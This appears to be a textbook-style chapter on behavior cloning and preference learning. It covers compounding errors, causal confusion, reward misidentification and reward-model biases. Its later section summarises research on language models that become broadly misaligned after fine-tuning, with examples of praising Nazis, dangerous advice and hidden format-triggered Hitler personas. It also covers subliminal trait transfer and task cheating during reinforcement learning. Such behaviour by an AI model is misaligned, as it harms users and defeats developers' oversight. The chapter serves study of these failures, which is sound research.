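In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that plain cloning can match DAgger's dependence on the length of the task if it uses log loss as its measure of error. This weakens the strong case that the earlier results seemed to make for going back to the expert. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Added up over a recording, it measures how probable the policy makes the expert's entire trajectory, so Foster and colleagues can limit the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The older analysis starts from the average error per step.

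In the example above, the chance of at least one error rose from 9.5% to 18% when the run grew from 100 to 200 steps, because the error rate per step stayed the same. Foster and colleagues show that with a fixed number of recordings this chance need not rise, since longer recordings also contain more information about the policy. If the chance stays constant, the learner's performance gap with the demonstrator grows at most in proportion to the run length T, because a learner that never recovers can lose at most the rest of its run. If the maximum loss per run is fixed, as when all that matters is whether a parcel arrives, the gap does not grow with T.

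In the experiments, clones of a simulated walking robot and of a player of the Atari game Beamrider fell no further behind their experts on longer runs, once rewards were scaled to make runs of different lengths comparable.

The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses one policy throughout. Quadratic growth can return if the learner learns a separate policy for each step, or if the expert acts partly at random and errors are not recoverable. Super Tux Kart probably didn't meet these conditions, since a linear controller looking at a tiny image could hardly have reproduced a person's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues accept that going back to the expert is likely to help in practice, but think existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

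### Steering angles are never exactly right

A language model can choose exactly the same word as the person it imitates, but a robot's steering angle or joint position will nearly always differ slightly from the expert's. The guarantee for cloning with the log loss therefore does not carry over. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a one-millimetre gap that grew by 10% at each step would be nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

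This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves, and even if the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The proof uses two such systems, each with an expert who keeps it stable but would make the other one unstable. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which system the learner is in, so if it follows a smooth policy that imitates the expert closely, its errors will grow in one of the two. The learner could avoid this by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

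The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy of this simple kind. That includes methods that first infer a reward function but never let the learner practise. So a better way of interpreting the same demonstrations may not be enough for a robot.

One remedy is to collect different demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning keeps its errors small if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough and the expert steers the system back after disturbances. Another remedy is to change the policy. Many robots now use action chunking, choosing several actions at once and carrying them all out before looking again. Others use diffusion policies, which generate actions with the kind of model used for images and can express several ways of doing the task. Both methods reduced the growth of errors in the simulations.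 But if the system itself is unstable, no algorithm or policy design that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why chunking, or carrying out several actions without looking in between, works. In a stable system, the danger comes from the learner's own reactions, each of which can amplify the last error. Acting for a few steps without reacting gives the error time to die down. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to carry them out, because predicting several actions and then choosing again after the first does not give the same protection.

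For systems that are not stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations, but record the actions the expert intended. The disturbances push the expert slightly off course, so the recordings show how to recover. Pomerleau's shifted images serve the same purpose, but here the expert supplies the recoveries. On a simulated running robot, the method did about as well as methods that return to the expert in several rounds. The proof requires smooth dynamics and an expert who can recover from small pushes. The disturbances mainly teach the learner about situations close to the expert's usual path, so an expert who always jumps early would probably still not show it what to do when Mario is pressed against a wall.

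### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

Recent robots still show the weakness that Ross and colleagues found in games. In *DreamVLA* (2026), a simulated humanoid learned four tasks from an expert policy. With 200 demonstrations, it succeeded in 0%, 51%, 59% and 0% of attempts. Quadrupling the demonstrations to 800 made almost no difference (0%, 54%, 57% and 0%). When three rounds of DAgger supplied the extra 600 trajectories instead, success rose to 54%, 60%, 69% and 18%.

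Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, made a similar comparison with human operators and mostly real robots. For each of eight tasks, they started with a policy trained on demonstrations, then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 trajectories in which an operator watched the robot and took over when it was about to fail. They collected the corrections in four rounds and retrained the policy after each round. The table gives the success rates for five of the tasks and the average for all eight.

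| Task | Original policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 corrected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing strawberries (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Inserting a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

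Each percentage for the real robots comes from only 25 attempts, and in the two simulated tasks a program made the corrective movements while a person decided when to step in. Even so, an average difference of 35.6 percentage points is large. More demonstrations helped a lot on some tasks, such as preparing breakfast bowls, where the original policy hardly ever succeeded. The time operators spent in control during each attempt also fell by 72% over the four rounds, so the corrections became less work.

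An operator who takes over from a robot is also judging that it was about to go wrong. Ai and colleagues recorded when operators took over, but the training method that worked best in their simulations used these records only to select data. The robot learned from the original demonstrations and from what the operator did after taking over, but not from its own actions just before the takeover, which the operator had in effect judged to be bad.

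## The brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

Pomerleau's network could learn to steer by a ditch beside the road. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate the same fault with a cloned driver whose camera takes in both the windscreen and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever someone presses the brake. In the recordings, the light is on in nearly every picture of the driver braking, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it brakes. A second clone learns from the same recordings with the dashboard covered. It can't see the light, so it learns to brake for a pedestrian in the road instead, and it drives well.

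### Why a good test score can hide the fault

De Haan and colleagues draw the situation as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. A moment ago, a pedestrian was in the road and the driver was braking. Arrows run from that earlier moment to the pedestrian, whom the camera still sees, and to the brake light, which the braking switched on. Of these two, only the pedestrian has an arrow to the driver's next action. The light and the action are correlated because the earlier moment influences both. Statisticians call a shared cause like this a confounder.

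If someone switched the brake light on and off at random while the expert drove, the expert would ignore it and the correlation between the light and braking would disappear. Ordinary recordings contain no such interventions, so the light in them changes only when the expert presses or releases the brake.

Some invented numbers show how accurate the wrong rule can be. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and includes ten stops of 50 frames each, and the light always lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails on the first frame of each stop and on the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is 98% accurate. A rule that looks for pedestrians but misreads 3% of the frames is 97% accurate. The first rule would also score higher on new recordings of the same driver. But if each rule controls the pedal, the first never brakes, while the second usually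 brakes within a frame or two.

This is also why more information can make a clone worse. With the dashboard covered, the clone can't learn to brake only when the light is on, which is the rule that scores best in training. The failure is a case of covariate shift, since the light depends on the clone's own braking once it is driving. But the failure doesn't have to build up from small errors, because the clone already fails to brake for the first pedestrian it meets.

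### Adding the previous action

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in several standard problems. Two were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They also used the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The experts were programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning.

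The clones made almost no errors on held-out recordings, with or without the extra input. When they had to act for themselves, the clones without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while the clones with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the clone that could see the previous action predicted the expert's held-out moves better but played worse.

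Correlation strength is not enough to identify the decoy input. In MountainCar, the decoy was the previous action, which carried 0.654 bits of information about the next one, while the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707. A common statistical test checks whether an input still helps to predict the action when the previous moment is already known. It fails here because the car's present state follows exactly from its previous state and action, so all three figures fall below 0.03.

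The researchers planted these decoys, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce a driving result from Dequan Wang and colleagues that involved no planted decoy. Wang's team trained models to imitate drivers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, some with a record of where the car had just been and some without.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
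| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The history improved the predictions but made the driving worse. The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), so they would be weak evidence on their own, but all three measures of driving were worse with history.

### Finding the cause by intervening

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out which one works. Each of the input's n features may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. They described each Pong screen with 30 features, which gives about a billion sets. They trained a single network to cover them all, hiding a random selection of features each time and supplying a list of the ones that remained. After training, the network given any such list acts as the policy for that set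 of causes.

Choosing between the lists requires new information. One way to get it is to let the network act with different lists and work out which features are associated with a high total reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes after tens of attempts. In Pong and UpNDown, it made the clones perform as well as similar clones that had never seen the decoy.

The other way is to find situations where the lists lead to different actions and ask the expert what to do there. This also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. It did not work in the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues attribute this to agreement with the expert being an imperfect guide to the score.

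The more successful method therefore relies on a reward, so somebody must already have specified what counts as doing well. People often use demonstrations because they can't specify this. Both methods also need input features that each represent one thing. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each mixed real causes with the decoy, the reward after questioning the expert fell from −140 to −165.

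### Copycats

While a car waits at a red light, you can predict what its driver will do by assuming they will repeat their last action, until the light turns green and they set off. A clone that had learned this rule would wait at the light for ever. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the clone can infer the last action from recent observations. Two successive camera images are often enough to infer it.

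As a test, they tried to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The clone was easier to predict than the expert for all six simulated robots, and clones that repeated themselves more tended to perform worse. One walking robot kept its right knee straight until it fell over, and some clones of a running robot never moved.

Removing the history is not a good fix, because these robots could sense the positions of their joints but not their speeds, and clones with access to the history did better on five of the six tasks. Wen and colleagues therefore kept the history and tried to remove only the misleading part. They trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make that prediction fail. The second network also receives the next action, so the policy is not rewarded for discarding information that the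 two actions share.

The method raised the walking robot's average reward from 592 to 1,296, though the expert it imitated earned 2,428. For the hopping robot, one version of the method had over ten times the plain clone's error on held-out actions, yet earned more than twice the reward. The method did not significantly improve policies that worked from images.

The man comforting his bereaved friend sits still for most of the film. A model trained to imitate him could match almost every frame by continuing to sit still, but it would never put a hand on her arm as he does.

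### Comparisons can mislead too

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that comparisons often fail to reveal the goal, even though someone who compares two results can see how each turned out. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot trajectories, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards. A program made the comparisons using each task's true reward function, so the labels contained no human mistakes.

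| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies above the good ones, so the robots had successfully maximised the wrong reward. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because fast movement was weakly correlated with success in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly every trajectory approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back usually also moved it closer to the mouth. The reward model gave higher scores for moving it back, and the robot took the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

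Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds. In the reaching task, this helped almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help in the feeding task, where the reward model had learned to use a relevant input incorrectly.

Noise in the comparisons made the robots behave much worse without lowering test accuracy much. The simulated judges chose by the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, gave too little weight to early moments, skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. In one test with the noisy-choice formula, the robots did much worse even though fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

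In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. The robot could therefore do the task without seeing the food, but the reward model needed that information to learn why some attempts were better than others.

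Scratching was even harder. More data, a larger model, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs were not enough. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input showing whether a scratch had occurred, which in effect gave the reward model the concept it had failed to learn.

An example in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) shows what is missing from such data. An agent carries a glass of water to a goal and stops there. The water grows calm whenever the agent stands still, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. Comparing a successful trip with one that ended somewhere else would expose the mistake. Chen and colleagues' method picks the most informative trips and sorts them into a single ranking. It had the highest average return in five of six tasks,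 though the statistical evidence was fairly weak.

### Lists, jargon and flattery

Reward models for text have similar weaknesses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. People judged 100 pairs of each kind, as did four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's (+0.36).

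This may have come from the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Annotators may have liked the lists themselves, or the answers with lists may also have been more complete. The recorded choice is the same either way, so a reward model that gives credit for the list itself fits the data well. In the new tests, the reward models' preferences matched people's most closely on lists, so the preference for lists may be largely genuine.

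Correcting for one feature can make a model exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. The average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. This is probably because a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident.

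Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved elsewhere, even if the score is calculated using the true reward. Developers have to examine what the model writes after training, just as they have to test a cloned driver by letting it drive.

### Recording what the expert attends to

Some researchers collect a second signal along with the demonstrations. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes while they played 15 Atari games and drove a simulated car. For each image, the method maps where the person was looking at that moment and just before and after it. Training then encourages the network's internal activity to be strongest in those places. The policy does not need gaze data after training.

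When the games displayed the previous action on the screen, GABRIL scored on average 27.1% higher than plain cloning, and the best rival method scored 17.9% higher. Combining GABRIL with that rival, which also uses gaze, raised the gain over plain cloning to 32.7%. In the driving simulator, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. It still worked reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze data in the two games where the researchers tried this. GABRIL does not address copycat behaviour, because a map of where someone looked cannot show that the clone is relying too much on the past.

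In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ask teachers to point out what matters. If a cup always stands next to a bowl, a robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl. With CIVIL, the teacher sticks a small marker on the cup and says "pick up the cup" while demonstrating. The software blacks out everything in the image except the objects the teacher marked or named, and the robot learns from what is left. Further training teaches it to extract the same information from complete images, so it can later work without markers or instructions.

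In a simulation, the robot learned to pick up a block from the left and right sides of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, where the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Ten people then taught a real arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each method. They gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech, and about eleven without. The robot succeeded in over 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with plain cloning. The extra information seems to have helped more than the extra demonstrations, though the study was small, with nine test arrangements, and eight of the ten people had dealt with robots before.

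Markers and speech only work if people know what they are responding to. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some visual cues are subconscious. The people in Lazarus and McCleary's experiment could not have marked the syllables that made them expect a shock. Tracking people's gaze may capture some of what they cannot report, but it also picks up distractions.

Even a perfect record of what an expert paid attention to doesn't show all of their reasons. A driver who watches a pedestrian and brakes may be trying to avoid hurting someone, or to avoid losing their licence. On a busy street, both motives lead to the same glances and the same braking. Demonstrations and comparisons reveal a person's reasons only if they include cases where different reasons would have led to different choices. One such case might be a pedestrian crossing an empty road at night, when the driver has no chance of getting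 caught. If the recordings contain no such cases, a model that has learned either motive will fit them equally well.

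## Language models that copy more than the examples show

Developers train language models on examples that can fit more than one motive, as the braking driver's recordings did, and this training can teach the models traits that nobody intended.

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This is a form of behavior cloning if the model learns to predict the example answers word by word. In two experiments from 2025, fine-tuning also changed how models behaved on subjects the examples never mentioned. Unlike in causal confusion, the model may copy the examples correctly and still behave in ways its developers didn't expect on other subjects.

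### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code. The data paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

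In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times each. Another language model grades the answers and counts those that are harmful or hostile but coherent.

Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. After Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four smaller models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in one field at a time (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the general questions.

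| Model | Trained on bad medical advice | Trained on bad legal advice | Trained on bad security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

After training on good advice in the same fields, no model gave misaligned answers more than 0.42% of the time.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code did not make the models broadly misaligned, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students of secure programming what to avoid. Adding a sentence about the purpose changed what the models learned from the same code. The researchers suggested that a request for class material gives the assistant a reason to write insecure code without malice. Similarly, viewers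 learn something different from a film of a salesman pressing a bereaved woman to buy the oak coffin if it opens by saying that it teaches people to resist such tactics.

### A character who would give such answers

One explanation for these results is that the model infers what kind of character would produce the examples and then behaves like that character in other situations. The text it was first trained on contains many such characters.

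Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret, to find features that became more active after training on bad advice. Artificially strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In Gemma 3, Vetter and colleagues strengthened a single feature that normally responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an evil mode, and got misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning.

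*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether the character exists before fine-tuning. It identified a small group of directions in the activity of the original Qwen2.5-14B model. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning draws on something the model already has, though it comes from one model.

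Reinforcement learning produces the effect too. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, so the model learned from a score and had no bad examples to copy. It still became broadly misaligned in many cases, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

Other findings are harder to explain by saying that the model adopts an evil character. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model perceives malice even in these tastes, which seems doubtful. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spreads more readily to the same kind of task than to the same subject.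 For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring tends to do worse at tutoring in finance than at critiquing medical texts. A character who is simply evil should behave equally badly at both. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain such results by how models generalize from data, without treating the models as people. The two approaches are compatible if "character" is shorthand for a group of habits that a model learned together.

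### Preferences in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from examples that show no sign of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and used 10,000 of them to train a student, which was a copy of the same model without the instruction about the animal. When the animal was the wolf, the student named it as a favourite in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, in the best of the standard settings for Qwen2.5-7B.

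*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that even models shown hundreds or thousands of the number lists in a prompt could not identify the animal, and that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. So the student is unlikely to be inferring what sort of character writes such lists.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. They proved a theorem to this effect for small training steps. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training moves the teacher a small distance ε in a direction v. Its output for an input x then changes by about εJ(x)v, where J(x) describes how that output responds to small changes in the parameters. A student that takes a small step of size α to reduce its squared difference from the teacher moves by Δ, and

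v · Δ = αε Σ |J(x)v|² ≥ 0

The sum is over the training inputs and cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's new parameters, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's step made the teacher more likely to choose owls, the student's step will generally make the student more likely to choose them too.

A made-up network with two parameters, a and b, shows why it matters that the teacher and student start out the same. Both parameters begin at zero. The network's preference for owls equals a, and its choice of numbers depends on a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises a + b to 0.1. A student whose numbers also depend on a + b learns to match the teacher's by raising a and b equally, to 0.05 each, so its preference for owls becomes half as strong as the teacher's. If another student's numbers depend on b − a instead, learning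 to match the teacher's numbers lowers a to −0.05, so its preference for owls falls.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the effect depends on arbitrary wiring of this kind. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. With the noise, the change in preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as a cat lover writing more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. They tried only one version of this test, so the result is only suggestive.

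A student model does not always pick up the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. After training on output from a teacher that favored vermilion, a student was tens of thousands of times as likely as a control student to name red, but only about 1.2 times as likely to name vermilion. Gains tended to go to related answers, so the pattern of transfer cannot be wholly arbitrary.

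The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students through a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. Even with the adapter, the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe, using different settings, got Llama students to choose the teacher's animal almost every time. But data can still contain traces of the teacher's hidden instruction when the transfer fails. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered that instruction even from lists that had barely changed the student.

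### Separating the teacher from the text

In the usual experiment, the teacher both writes the examples and supplies the trait. Askin and colleagues separated these roles using distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to words. Their teachers were copies of Llama 3.1 8B that gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored each word, the student's rate of misaligned answers still rose to 67.2%. The rate rose to 21.8% when the text consisted of reference solutions to maths problems.

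They also had one misaligned teacher supply the probabilities for text written by a model that was misaligned in a different way, and trained a student to match them. The student misbehaved like the teacher, not like the model that wrote the text. The choice of text mainly affected how much misalignment the student picked up. This supports the idea that a student can become more like its teacher whatever the examples are about, and a developer who inspects only the text would miss the change.

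The same idea explains the class control poorly, since the code was identical in both conditions and only the users' requests differed. An inferred character explains that control well but does little to explain the results with shuffled numbers. Both processes probably occur, and both may affect a model trained on another model's answers at the same time.

### Naming the unwanted trait

If a stated purpose can change what examples teach, developers can add one deliberately. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model replied in English but still often used capitals. They think the sentence makes Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to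 change its general behaviour.

The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code in the same way, while the model still learned to write the code. A similar sentence that mentioned no fault had no such effect. The prompt can even rely on a fact the model has only just learned. After Tan and colleagues taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, that prompts which bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tend to protect better against it.

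The protection is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues retested the class control and confirmed that GPT-4.1 trained on it behaved well on the standard questions. But when they presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. So the sentence about the class had partly taught at least one model when to misbehave.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 answers. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time. Excluding one model that this method,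 called inoculation, had failed to protect, the models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was present. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that how closely a prompt's wording matches the inoculation prompt only partly predicts whether it will bring a trait back. A better predictor is how similar the model's internal activity is under the two prompts. Developers could use this to look for triggers they would not think of.

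Diluting bad examples with good ones can also hide the problem. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test. When they asked it to format its answers like code, the rate was 25.0%.

Even so, inoculation often reduces harm in ordinary use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has described using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and cites evidence that it only partly protects against cheating on tasks during reinforcement learning. Inoculation may work better when a model trains on answers it has written itself. In one test by Dubiński and colleagues, repeating the inoculation prompt after such training produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

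### When the demonstrator is a person

A person's demonstrations could plausibly suggest a character to a model. Somebody who writes careless answers for strangers shows an attitude toward them, and models are trained on a great deal of human writing about such people. But there is little direct evidence of this effect so far. Vetter and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, every experiment that has shown emergent misalignment used model-written examples or reinforcement learning.

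Wang and colleagues collected web pages that strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, many of them about villains and domination, and trained models on lightly cleaned versions. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages raised misalignment to about 11%, with far less incoherence. They also tried human-written data and saw broad misalignment only when training made the model slightly incoherent or the model was already slightly misaligned.

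These results weaken the case for human demonstrators but do not refute it. A blog post about a villain differs from an example of an assistant giving someone bad help, and Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing made the difference. A fairer test would use subtly bad advice that people were paid to write in the same format.

A human teacher cannot pass on traits through shared parameters, because a person and a language model do not start from the same network. A woman who loves owls may have odd habits when she writes lists of numbers, but there is no reason for the model to connect those habits with owls unless people commonly make that connection. Traits could still pass through shared parameters if she asks a copy of the student model to draft her demonstrations and corrects only the mistakes she notices.

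## Backflips and drone loops: judging what one cannot do or define

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. No person can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, and steering its joints through one by hand would be extremely difficult. But most people could watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgments to train the simulated robot Hopper, which de Haan and colleagues later used.

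Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The policy controls the robot, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. A person watches pairs of clips from these attempts, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or says they can't tell.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

As the policy improves, the person judges its newer attempts. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, answering about 900 questions in less than an hour while Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

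### From choices to rewards

The reward model is a neural network that gives each moment of a clip a number. To train it, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which is the two-option case of the formula for the robot and the rug:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for each clip, added up over all its moments. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 1, the person should prefer clip 1 about 88% of the time. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

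Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's answers more probable, using log loss to measure error. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the person picks clip 1 and 2.13 if they pick clip 2, so an answer to which the model gave a low probability leads to a much larger correction. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards pairs the person couldn't judge.

Under the plain formula, a person almost never picks a much worse clip. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 88% to 84% and caps every prediction at 95%.

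The researchers asked people to compare clips because comparisons were more consistent than scores for individual clips. Comparing clips also worked much better than comparing single frames. The model learned more from each answer when the clips were longer, but longer clips took more time to watch. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The software trained three reward models and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

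Adding up rewards moment by moment limits what the model can learn. Suppose someone wants two backflips in a single jump. Halfway through a rotation, the robot's position and speed may be the same on the first flip as on the second, so a reward that depends only on the present moment can't count the flips. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model that considers earlier moments and weights some more than others. With this model, the robot Hopper learned the double backflip from 300 comparisons, but it failed to learn it with a moment-by-moment reward.

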